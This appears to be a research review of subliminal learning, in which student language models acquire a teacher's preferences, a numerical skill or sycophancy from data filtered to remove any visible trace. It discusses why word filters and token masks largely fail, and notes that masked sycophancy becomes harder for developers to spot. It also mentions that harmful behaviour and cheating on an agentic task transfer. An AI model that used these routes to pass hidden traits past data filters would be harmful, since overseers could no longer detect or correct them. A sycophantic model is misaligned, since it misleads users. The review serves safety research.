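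To find such pairs, the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love an animal, asked for its favourite, and looked for the numbers with the highest probability as answers. They then used the system prompt to tell the model to love a number instead. With 087, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to one of the five most likely answers. With 23, the preference for "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for 7 of the same 18, and the two shared several successes and failures.

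The prompting results show that the model associates certain numbers with certain animals, but not that training on lists works the same way. Zur and colleagues also found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in lists from the teacher that loved that animal than in lists from other teachers, which is better evidence that training works this way.

They also tested a fix based on the theory. Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so an owl-loving GPT-4.1 nano teacher sampled only tokens with a probability above 0.05. The student's success rate fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare numbers contributed to the effect, but a substantial part of it had other causes.

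Zur and colleagues attribute the ties between tokens such as "owl" and "087" to the softmax bottleneck, as Madl does for masked words. But they identified their pairs from output probabilities and did not edit any unembedding rows, so their tests do not isolate the effect of the rows' geometry as orthogonalisation does. It is also unclear why training would place the rows for "owl" and "087" close together, since the two do not share contexts as "seven" and "eight" do.

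### Divergence tokens

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested the entanglement account against others in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. They derived a prediction from each of three explanations:

- If specific numbers encode the preference, shuffling the numbers should leave the transfer intact.
- If entangled numbers carry it, removing those numbers should reduce the transfer.
- If the student reconstructs the teacher's probabilities from many random samples, transfer should weaken when the teacher always writes its most likely token.

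They concluded that transfer can occur without global entanglement between tokens or leakage of the teacher's probabilities. Shuffling sharply reduced transfer in their Qwen and Gemma models, so global entanglement also failed to explain transfer in those models.

The researchers' own explanation depends on divergence tokens. To find them, they take a list generated by a cat-loving teacher and check what copies of the same model with other favourite animals would have generated at each position. The teachers diverge at about 5% to 18% of positions. At the rest they all agree, so the label contains little information about which animal its teacher preferred.

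Schrodi and colleagues then trained students on only part of each list. When they computed the loss only at divergence tokens, the preference still transferred. When they computed it only at the other positions, which make up 82% to 95% of the text, they found little or no transfer. They used the other teachers' answers only to locate the positions, not as training data. Masking the divergence tokens works where a word filter cannot, because the mask selects positions by comparing teachers, regardless of which string appears there. But it requires the developer to build teachers with other preferences, which is hard without some idea of the preference in question.

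Further experiments support the result. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which tokens or examples to remove. Removing divergence tokens worked best for most animals and models. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, the trait was a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. It transferred in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, which was within noise. But the entanglement between tokens predicted which letters transferred most strongly. The student may therefore pick up the signal at divergence tokens, while the model's geometry influences which preferences it can produce.

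Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how strongly each whole response reflects the teacher's preference. For a response r they define a preference gap:

G(r) = log P(r | biased prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt)

The average runs over several neutral system prompts. A positive gap means the response is more likely from a teacher with the preference. The gap's average over the biased teacher's responses equals an average KL divergence between its biased and neutral behaviour, so that average cannot be negative. In experiments with animal preferences and harmful behaviour, number lists from the biased teacher had a higher length-adjusted average gap than lists written under a neutral prompt.

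Training on a single response with a large gap may not move the student far. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a response's gap and the effect of training on it once was 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the responses into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Small effects in a consistent direction add up while the rest largely cancel, so it is difficult to find the responsible examples by inspecting them one at a time.

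Madl's test with a favourite digit shows that overlapping rows can also contribute inside number lists. The digit's probability rose slightly under the mask, and the rise disappeared after orthogonalisation. Of the digit's 40 nearest neighbours, 36 were other number tokens, which filled the lists. In Pythia the rise was the same whether the student trained on the teacher's most likely tokens or on lists the teacher had written. In Qwen3.5-0.8B the digit's probability reached 0.018 with the first method and 0.011 with the second. Madl does not claim that this is the main route for preferences in number lists. Because his target was itself a number, the test shows that "eight" can carry a preference for "seven" in this format, but not that "087" can carry a preference for owls.

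### Lists that match only the number frequencies

Tang and colleagues found that small models learn more of a teacher's bias from lists with the right numbers in a random order than the shuffling tests would suggest. They took the first number from each of 10,000 replies by a biased teacher and counted how often each number appeared. They then took lists written by the untuned model and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it.

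Across four preferences and three versions of Pythia-160M, these lists kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer that the teacher's own lists produced. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, tested with a preference for elephants, they kept between 5% and 36%. The share also changed during pretraining. For a preference for dogs in Pythia-160M, it was 62% in the finished model but close to 100% at two earlier checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). The share depended mainly on which checkpoint was the teacher and very little on the student.

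These results conflict with the shuffling tests only if every model encodes a preference in the same way. Tang and colleagues used small base models, while the shuffling tests used GPT-4.1 nano and larger instruction-tuned models. The results could be reconciled if a small teacher favours the same few numbers everywhere, so that their frequencies contain most of the signal, while a larger one chooses numbers based on those that precede them. No experiment has yet tested this by varying size and instruction tuning separately.

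The frequencies can affect a model even without a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers between 0 and 999. For each number in the lists, they estimated how much training on it would push the model towards naming a chosen animal as its favourite. They then trained a new copy on the same lists but left selected numbers out of the loss. Masking the numbers that pushed against elephants, for instance, made the model more likely to name elephants.

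In this case the mask itself creates the preference, so masking a harmless-looking set of tokens is not always neutral. Random numbers push the model in many directions, and leaving out those that push one way gives the others more influence. The method works best in models that treat a multi-digit number as a single token, and which numbers work differs even between models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds. Long and Paulo describe the work as a preliminary note and are unsure why the method works.

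### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer to Qwen2.5 or between several GPT models. Tang and colleagues examined the role of the base model more closely by changing one shared property at a time, including the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, the pretraining text and the architecture.

The published Pythia models that were supposed to differ in their starting weights turned out to share them, so the researchers retrained two. For each combination, they ran a large sweep of training settings and compared the students with controls trained on lists from an untuned model. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and how large the rise was among those students.

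| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median rise (percentage points) | Largest rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
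| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 students exceeded every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 229. Transfer therefore does not require identical starting weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only models that share them.

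The effects were small, even when statistically significant. Most students with a different base model stayed within the range of the controls, and the typical rise among the rest was one to three points. An experiment that samples answers from a few students could easily miss an effect that small. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between Qwen, Llama and Gemma than within one model. For number lists, using a different base model seems to reduce the risk substantially but not eliminate it.

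It would be unwise to choose a model based on a same-model test, because a teacher that barely affects a copy of itself may still affect another student. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up develop separately. A Pythia-160M checkpoint from about 60% of the way through pretraining was a weak student for every teacher, but its lists had a larger effect on later checkpoints than on itself. Swapping the roles of two models could also change the result considerably.

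### Low-rank training and the system prompt

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on the way researchers usually train the student. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

The matrices B and A are narrow, and their rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. α sets the scale of the correction. Developers use LoRA because it needs far less memory than full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

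Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number lists at many ranks. Transfer was weak at the lowest ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks and absent under full fine-tuning. The best rank was 8 for the cat preference and 64 for the eagle preference. They suggest that a student can match the lists either by learning the digit frequencies directly or by adopting the preference that produces them, and that an intermediate rank favours adopting the preference.

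Other experiments support a weaker version of this claim. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tuned the learning rate separately at each rank, because lower ranks needed larger ones. Transfer then fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256 for all four animals tested. This suggests that the learning rate caused the weak results at the lowest ranks in Nief and colleagues' experiments. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists still produced no transfer, and LoRA gave stronger transfer than full fine-tuning in two further settings.

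But transfer sometimes occurs under full fine-tuning too. Tang and colleagues found it in a Pythia-160M fully fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, generated cats more often than the original model did. The same researchers trained LoRA students on 100,000 lists and found that the effect declined little at high ranks. The log-probability of the preferred answer rose by 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, so its probability rose by factors of roughly 48 and 31. Low-rank training thus strengthens the effect but is not required for it.

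The effect still matters in practice despite the objection, because many developers use LoRA. The objection also does not fully explain the original result, because Cloud and colleagues trained their GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service adjusts the weights.

Nief and colleagues also found that a student can show its preference mainly under the system prompt used in training. They trained students to prefer wolves with Qwen's default system prompt in place. When they asked for a favourite animal under the same prompt, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Without a system prompt, it never exceeded 13.1%. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. A developer who tests the student without the training prompt could therefore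 wrongly conclude that it has no preference.

### Faithful paraphrases

Developers train assistants on prose rewritten by another model more often than on lists of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tests whether a preference can pass through the wording of a text when the meaning stays fixed. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher, whose system prompt expressed a love of one animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences about 15 times each. The sentences were unrelated to animals; one, for example, described how microscopes work. The task instructions stressed that the teacher should preserve the original meaning and that its own views were irrelevant.

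The filter was much stricter than a word list. The researchers removed paraphrases that contained words related to the animal, and they also discarded any that a second language model scored at 0.95 or less for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A third model checked some of the remaining paraphrases and rejected only about 2%. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and compared it with a student whose teacher had no system prompt.

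In a second experiment, the sentences insulted the teacher's preferred animal. For example, a teacher that preferred dolphins had to paraphrase statements that dolphins are vicious or ugly. The researchers did not remove animal words here, since the sentences were about the animal.

| Teacher's favourite | Rise with unrelated sentences (percentage points) | Rise with sentences against the animal (percentage points) |
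|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the second column. A student trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, not significantly different from 31.8% before training. The content of the text did little to raise or lower the preference. Deleting every sentence that mentions dolphins would have removed all the data in the second experiment and none in the first, where the effect was about the same size.

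The large effects are convincing, but the small ones need more support. Gisler and colleagues' confidence intervals account for variation between the 50 test questions but not between training runs. Nief and colleagues found that results with number lists depended heavily on the random seed used to generate the data, so a rise of two or three points could come from the choice of seed. Gisler and colleagues also did not have people check the paraphrases, and they concede that slight differences in meaning may remain. They did compare word counts. For example, "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, a difference far too small to explain a rise of 19 points.

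Blank and colleagues obtained the same kind of transfer with a different model and different text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a preference for tigers paraphrased a public set of instructions and answers, and the student came to prefer tigers too. As with number lists, they could attribute the effect to a single steering vector. Nief and colleagues had found no transfer through number lists in Llama 3.1, so a model that appears resistant in one format may not be in another.

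In both paraphrase experiments, the teacher and the student were the same model. Tang and colleagues cite other studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which can contain a wider range of associations than a list of numbers.

### Rankings by a biased judge

The teacher can judge text instead of writing it. Developers often train a model on comparisons in which a second model, the judge, marks one answer as better than another. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a judge can pass on a preference by ranking answers that a neutral model has written.

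Their student, a Qwen2.5-7B model with no special preference, wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model with a system prompt expressing love for cats, lions or pandas. The researchers scored each list by how much more likely it was under the judge's biased prompt than under a neutral one, which is essentially Liu and colleagues' preference gap. They marked the highest-scoring list as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

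The researchers trained the student on these choices in two ways: supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred lists, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raised the probability of the preferred list relative to the rejected one. They then asked the student to choose its favourite from five animals and measured the change in the target's share of the probability, relative to a control whose judge had no preference.

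Supervised fine-tuning raised the preference for cats by only 0.9 points and for lions by 2.0, while DPO raised them by 5.5 and 9.5. A student trained on lists written by a biased teacher, as in Cloud and colleagues' method, gained 6.5 points for cats and 1.4 for lions. Swapping the labels, so that DPO favoured the lists the cat-loving judge had ranked lowest, lowered the preference for cats by 7.9 points. This reversal is good evidence that the ranking caused the change, because both students trained on the same text. The effect was weakest for pandas.

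A word filter has nothing to remove from this data. Every list came from a model with no special preference, and the judge influences the data only through which lists it selects. Magistrali and colleagues describe the signal as one bit per comparison, but choosing a best and a worst list from five allows 20 possible outcomes, or about 4.3 bits per prompt, which is still far less information than the text of a whole response contains.

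The researchers measured the judge's preference with unusual precision, calculating its scores from the exact probabilities it assigned to each list under two different system prompts. In practice, most judges only output their choice of answer. Magistrali and colleagues also tried such a judge, but they describe those tests as preliminary and limited, so it remains uncertain how much of the effect would persist in an ordinary training pipeline.

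## A numerical skill learned with digits masked

Most of the traits in the experiments above are simple, in that the student becomes more likely to produce one animal, one digit or one answer letter. Some are even simpler than a preference, because the student mainly learns the topic. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students whose teacher hated cats named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, against 42% for students whose teacher loved cats and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for owls and for the colour crimson.

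A skill is harder to explain this way, because the right answer depends on the question. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to do an arbitrary calculation on numbers, then tested whether a student could learn it from texts and soft labels that contained no digits.

### Learning a random network from word lists

The calculation is a small neural network with random weights. It takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50 and returns four others. For example, the inputs −4, −16, −3 and 25 give 5, 6, −3 and 3. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units each and 420 parameters. Since the weights are random, no pretraining text could have described this calculation.

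The teacher was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers trained it with LoRA on the attention layers only, and it needed 50,000 worked examples, repeated five times, to learn the calculation well. The teacher then extended 250,000 short word lists and answered 10,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The researchers discarded every text that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt, "Apply the secret learned neural mapping."

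They trained a fresh copy of the same model on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, after filtering those tokens too. For the word lists, they kept only tokens made of letters, commas and spaces. For the Alpaca answers, they dropped any token with a digit. In both cases they also dropped task words, sign words such as "minus" and number words such as "seven", then renormalised the remaining probabilities.

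This mask covers only the teacher's side, so training slightly lowers the student's probability of producing digits at every position. Yet when the researchers gave the student the task's prompt, it answered each of the 3,000 test questions with four whole numbers, written in the digit tokens that the mask had removed.

### R² and the baselines

The main measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's answers account for. For one of the four outputs it is

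R² = 1 − Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is the correct answer to question i, ŷ_i is the model's answer and ȳ is the average correct answer. Suppose the correct answers to three questions are −6, 0 and 6, and a model gives −3, 0 and 3. Its squared errors add up to 18. Always answering 0, the average, would give 72, so R² is 1 − 18/72, or 0.75. Perfect answers score 1, and a model that does worse than always answering the average scores below zero. The table gives the mean R² over the four outputs and the average size of the error.

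| Source of the answers | Mean absolute error | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|
| The same average answer every time | 5.46 | 0.00 |
| Linear fit | 4.48 | 0.27 |
| Student trained on soft labels | 3.73 | 0.38 |
| Student trained on sampled tokens | 5.88 | 0.00 |
| Teacher | 1.05 | 0.92 |

A student that learned only the typical size of the answers would score about zero, so the first row rules out that explanation. The linear fit predicts each output as a weighted sum of the four inputs. Unlike the student, which never saw a correct answer, it was fitted to the correct answers to the 50,000 training questions, so hardly any other linear rule could do better. A student that scores well above the linear fit's 0.27 must therefore have learned some of the network's non-linear behaviour.

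The untrained model gave a valid four-number answer to only 3 of the 3,000 questions, so the student learned the format in training. But the format is weaker evidence of transfer than the accuracy, because about 96% of the student's training examples were bare comma-separated lists, which could by themselves teach a model to answer with a bare list. Dubiński and colleagues did not train a control student on lists from the original model for this task, so the teacher's contribution to the format is unknown. The accuracy is stronger evidence because a teacher that had never learned the random network could not pass on any information about it.

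### Weaker results on two other networks

The R² of 0.38 is the best of three results. The researchers repeated the experiment with two more random networks of the same design.

| Random network | Teacher's R² | Linear fit's R² | Student's R² | Outputs on which the student beat the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 (main result) | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 3 of 4 |

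The students average 0.28, about the same as the linear fits. All three students clearly beat the constant answer, so each learned something about its network. The evidence for non-linear learning is less consistent and comes mostly from the second output, which a linear rule predicts poorly and on which all three students beat the linear fit. In the main experiment, the student scored 0.31 on that output and the linear fit scored 0.08.

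The teachers' accuracy does not explain the spread, since the best student had the least accurate teacher. For a simple preference, the teacher matters much more. Across 102 Pythia-160M teachers that favoured dogs, Tang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between how strongly the teacher preferred dogs and how much of the preference transferred. Three random networks are too few for a similar comparison. The confidence interval for the main result (0.37 to 0.40) accounts only for the choice of test questions, and a second training run on the same network could give a noticeably different score.

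### Why sampled tokens failed

Preferences can pass through either soft labels or sampled tokens, but the student learned the random network only from soft labels. When the labels were sampled tokens and the settings were otherwise the same, the student's R² was 0.00, although all its answers had the right format.

Without filtering, soft labels and sampled tokens give the same gradient on average, because each sampled token is a random draw from the soft label, but the gradient from sampled tokens is noisier. Suppose that learning the random network raised the teacher's probability for some word from 0.200 to 0.203. The soft label contains the new value exactly. Estimating it from samples with a standard error of 0.003 would take about 18,000 draws (0.2 · 0.8 / 0.003²) at the same point in the same text, and each text supplies only one.

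Small shifts in a consistent direction can still add up. This probably helps a student pick up a preference, which needs little information. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B student to match a cat-loving teacher's hidden state on only 2 to 5 of its 3,584 dimensions. The student still chose cats in 50% to 63% of its answers, against about 3% without the bias. A calculation with 420 parameters, by contrast, presumably requires many different adjustments, and noise can hide each of them.

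If noise is the obstacle, more data should help. Transfer also occurred in the paper's other experiments, on a conditional behaviour and on cheating in an agentic task. In one case, it came from sampled tokens with a much larger dataset. No one has tried a larger dataset of sampled tokens for the random network.

### How a calculation can pass through words

As with preferences, the signal passes through the shared network body. Matching the teacher's probabilities for words gives the student some of the weight changes that let the teacher do the calculation.

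Li and colleagues measured how much can pass this way in their image classifier. They trained the student only on the second set of outputs, with random noise as input, and it classified 75% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 8% without this training. Accuracy stayed at 8% when they froze the body and trained only that output layer, but reached 73% when they trained only the body.

This explains how a skill can pass between outputs, but not what form it takes inside the student. Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a preference as a single steering vector, and they found the same when the teacher wrote program code. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether one vector could also produce the calculation. They left the original model unchanged, added a vector at one layer on the last token of the prompt, and optimised the vector on correct answers to the task. The same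 vector can produce different answers to different questions because later layers combine it with each question's numbers.

The researchers then changed the questions in two ways that were absent from the teacher's training data. In one test they added 0.5 to every input, and in another they spelled out the input numbers as English words. The table gives the mean R².

| Test inputs | Linear fit | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
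|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Whole numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Numbers spelled out in words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

On familiar inputs the vector did as well as the student, so one constant shift can produce much of the calculation. On unfamiliar inputs the vector did much worse. The student's drop in performance looks more like the teacher's. With 0.5 added, the student and teacher both kept about 76% of their original R², as one would expect if the student had learned a weaker version of the teacher's method.

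The test does not rule out Blank and colleagues' account. The researchers fitted their vector to the task rather than extracting it from the student, and they added it at one token. Blank and colleagues steered the model at every token of the prompt in their code experiment. A vector extracted from the student and applied across the whole prompt might generalise better.

The prompted model was far less accurate than the student. Its average error was 12.30 when the prompt fully described the network's architecture but not its weights. With 128 worked examples in the prompt, the error was 5.59, still slightly worse than always guessing the average answer. By contrast, one sentence in a system prompt is enough to give a model a preference for owls.

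### Letter counting from ordinary answers

Sampled tokens did transfer a skill that the student already had in a weaker form. In Dubiński and colleagues' second task, the model reads 11 to 13 words and counts how often a given letter occurs. The test has equal numbers of questions for each answer from 0 to 10, so always giving the same answer would score 9.1%. The original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 27.3%.

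After fine-tuning on 39,600 counting questions, the teacher scored 97.6%. It then answered Alpaca instructions, and the researchers removed every prompt and answer that contained words related to counting letters or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of the remaining answers, with ordinary hard labels, improved to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%, so further training on general answers does not explain the gain.

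The gain was larger when the researchers restricted both the teacher's and the student's adapters to the attention layers. This teacher scored slightly lower, at 95.2%, but its student reached 59.8%. These figures are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than the random-network results.

A general habit of guessing higher or checking more carefully is an unlikely explanation. System prompts that encouraged either habit raised accuracy to 29.8% at most. An optimised steering vector reached 48.8%, more than the first student but less than the second. On texts where the letter occurred 11 to 15 times, beyond the range of the teacher's training, the second student scored 11.1%, the original model 0.1% and the steering vector 0%.

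Letter counting is a weaker test of masking than the random network. The filter targeted words about counting and spelling, so digits could remain in the answers. The result shows that removing a topic from hard-labelled text does not stop a related skill from improving, but it does not show that a student can acquire a new skill from such text.

The skill did not transfer to a different base model. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the original Qwen's. It reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly, so it could learn the skill. But Nemotron started at 9.8%, close to the score for always giving the same number, so it had little existing skill to strengthen. The different starting weights may therefore not be the only reason the transfer failed.

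### Neighbours of the digits

Madl reduced masked transfer by also masking the target's neighbours, but no one has run that test on the random network. Dubiński and colleagues' filter may already have removed many of these neighbours, because it dropped number words as well as digits, and most of a digit's nearest neighbours in Madl's test were other number tokens. Words more loosely connected to numbers could have stayed in the labels. The researchers did not measure how closely the remaining tokens' unembedding rows matched those of the digits, and they did not orthogonalise the digits' rows.

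A wider mask might affect the format more than the accuracy. Overlapping rows can raise all the digits together, which would make a numerical answer more likely. To give the correct number, the student also has to raise different digits for different inputs, which requires changes in the network body. Masking neighbours and measuring format and accuracy separately would test this. Restricting the student's softmax as well as the teacher's list would show whether the small downward push on the digits matters.

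The practical risk also depends on the training text. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the larger and more varied datasets used in production could strengthen transfer, though they did not test this. Narrow subject matter may weaken it. Li and colleagues trained students on text from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. The students named cats in 90.8% of answers when the teacher's text continued random numbers, and in 34.3% when it answered medical questions. No comparable figures exist for a skill.

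## Sycophancy learned with the agreement words masked

Sycophancy is more like a skill than a favourite word, because the model has to react to what the user has said. A developer who knows that a teacher is sycophantic might mask agreement words such as "yes" and "right", and corrections such as "no" and "wrong". Madl tested this mask on Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google, and the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Masking the neighbours of these words as well made little difference, although it almost eliminates the transfer of a single favourite word.

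### Measuring sycophancy

A model that agrees Sydney is the capital of Australia may be deferring to the user or may not know the answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore tests only facts the model gets right under a neutral prompt. It defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a false claim that contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. Madl also used only facts the model knew.

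Agreement with false claims can also rise because a model has become more agreeable in general. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) defines sycophancy as agreeing with or validating a user's incorrect statement, so a model that agrees with everything would meet that definition.

Trying to reduce sycophancy can cause the opposite problem. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested a steering vector meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct less sycophantic. The vector reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both of two opposite opinions, such as whether cats or dogs are better. But it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, which a test with only false statements would have missed.

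Madl's measure covers both sides. For each prompt he takes an agreement score A, the log-probability of a reply that agrees with the user minus the log-probability of one that corrects the user. He then computes

transfer = ΔA(false claims) − ΔA(true claims)

where Δ is the average change from the original model to the trained one. If agreement rises equally on both kinds of claim, the transfer is zero. The table shows this with invented numbers.

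| Model | A on false claims | A on true claims | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −5 | +5 | |
| Says yes more readily to everything | +1 | +11 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Agrees more with false claims | +4 | +6 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

A student that begins every reply with "yes" can still look sycophantic. It might score +10 on all claims, which gives a transfer of 15 − 5 = 10. Madl therefore also measured the probability of agreement words on factual prompts with no user claim, where an automatic "yes" would also appear. In another version, the model chose between options A and B, with the agreeing option assigned at random, so a bias toward the word "yes" could not affect the result.

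### The masked Gemma student

Madl made the teacher by fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B to agree when the user makes a claim and to answer neutrally otherwise. Its agreement score on held-out false claims rose from −5.2 to +15.2, which means it went from being about 180 times as likely to correct the user as to agree to being about 4 million times as likely to agree. On prompts without a claim, the teacher gave agreement words a probability of only 0.002, so its agreement depended on the user making a claim.

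He then trained a fresh copy of Gemma on the teacher's soft labels over held-out prompts containing claims, with the agreement and correction words masked on both sides. The table gives the results as fractions of the teacher's effect.

| Training | Fraction of the teacher's effect |
|---|---|
| No mask | 0.77 |
| Agreement and correction words masked | 0.63 (0.60 to 0.67 over three seeds) |
| Their neighbours masked as well | 0.59 |
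| Words masked, only the network body trained | 0.66 |
| Words masked, only the unembedding matrix trained | 0.08 |
| The same, trained longer to match the body's loss | 0.21 |

The mask removed less than a fifth of the effect, but it largely stopped the student from saying "yes" automatically. On prompts without a claim, the unmasked student gave agreement words a probability of 0.96, compared with 0.06 for the masked student. Part of the unmasked student's 0.77 therefore reflects this automatic "yes". The masked student's remaining sycophancy is harder to notice, because a developer who asked a few neutral questions would probably see that something was wrong with the unmasked student but not with the masked one.

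Madl also tested whether the student endorsed the user's false claim, with or without a word of agreement, for instance by naming Sydney as Australia's capital. The result was similar.

### Why masking the neighbours does little

The agreement score is easiest to analyse when each reply is a single word. For a prompt x,

A(x) = log p(yes | x) − log p(no | x) = (W_yes − W_no) · h(x)

because the sum in the softmax cancels. If the mask keeps both rows fixed, the transfer is

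(W_yes − W_no) · [Δh(false) − Δh(true)]

where the bracket compares the average change in the final hidden state on false claims with the change on true ones.

A preference for one word needs only the same shift in the hidden state on every prompt. That shift cancels in this formula. Sycophancy requires training to move the hidden state further towards "yes" on false claims than on true ones, so the student needs labels that show how the teacher responds to different prompts.

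Many words can provide that information. After a claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a sycophantic teacher is more likely to write about Sydney, and an honest one about Canberra. Neither city's name is a neighbour of "yes", but a student that learns to imitate the sycophantic teacher's continuations may also become more likely to agree.

Madl tested whether a longer list of masked words would stop this. He masked the tokens that best predicted whether the teacher would agree, along with their neighbours, up to a thousand tokens. For comparison, he masked other tokens matched for frequency and probability. The behaviour persisted, which rules out a short list of giveaway words as the sole cause. But a thousand tokens is less than 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary, so the signal could still be spread thinly over the rest.

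A general push towards agreement could also produce a positive transfer score, so the formula does not show that the student learned a separate rule for false claims. As with the steering vector for the random network, one constant push early in the network can have different effects on different prompts. When Buchan added the same vector at layer 8 on every prompt, agreement fell far more on some topics than on others, although it had started at similar rates (93% and 96%).

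### The network body and the unembedding matrix

Training only the body transferred as much sycophancy as training the whole model, while training only the unembedding matrix transferred very little. The matrix-only student had fitted the labels less well, so Madl kept training it until its loss matched the body-only student's. Its score rose from 0.08 to 0.21, and no seed came close to the body-only results.

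This comparison is weaker evidence than the gap suggests. The single-word agreement score cannot change if the hidden state and the unembedding rows for "yes" and "no" stay fixed. Training only the unembedding matrix under the mask is therefore unlikely to raise that score, whatever the labels contain.

Madl also swapped the body and unembedding matrix between the original model and the student after training, so that neither part had to learn the behaviour alone. To do this, he separated the unembedding matrix from the input embedding. The student's body with the original matrix kept essentially the whole effect, with a transfer score of 4.1 in Gemma-3-1B and 12.8 in Qwen2.5-3B. The original body with the student's matrix showed almost no effect. Both results held over three seeds.

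To check that the swap could detect a trait stored in the unembedding matrix, he wrote a preference for one word directly into that matrix in a Pythia model. The word's probability was 1.00 with the edited matrix and the original body, and 0.0001 with the original matrix and the student's body.

The swap does not fully answer the objection, because the student's matrix was also trained under the mask. Madl found that an ordinary masked word preference also moved with the body, reaching 0.48, and he accepts that the swap cannot distinguish such a preference from sycophancy. Masking the neighbours does distinguish them, because it removes most of the word preference but little of the sycophancy.

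### Generated replies and a separate judge

Free-form replies offer a fairer test of the unembedding matrix, because the mask left most of their words in the loss. Madl sampled replies from students built on Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. He had a separate model, Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, judge whether each reply agreed with the user's claim, without telling it whether the claim was true. He also trained placebo students on a non-committal teacher, to check whether the judge mistook fluent writing for agreement. The scores are again fractions of the teacher's effect.

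| Student | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the body trained | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Neighbours masked as well | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Only the unembedding matrix trained, at matched loss | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Placebo | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The matrix-only students were no more sycophantic than the placebos, which is better evidence for the role of the body than the scores on masked words are. Masking the neighbours may matter somewhat more in generated text, where students trained with the neighbours masked scored a fifth to a quarter lower than the body-only students.

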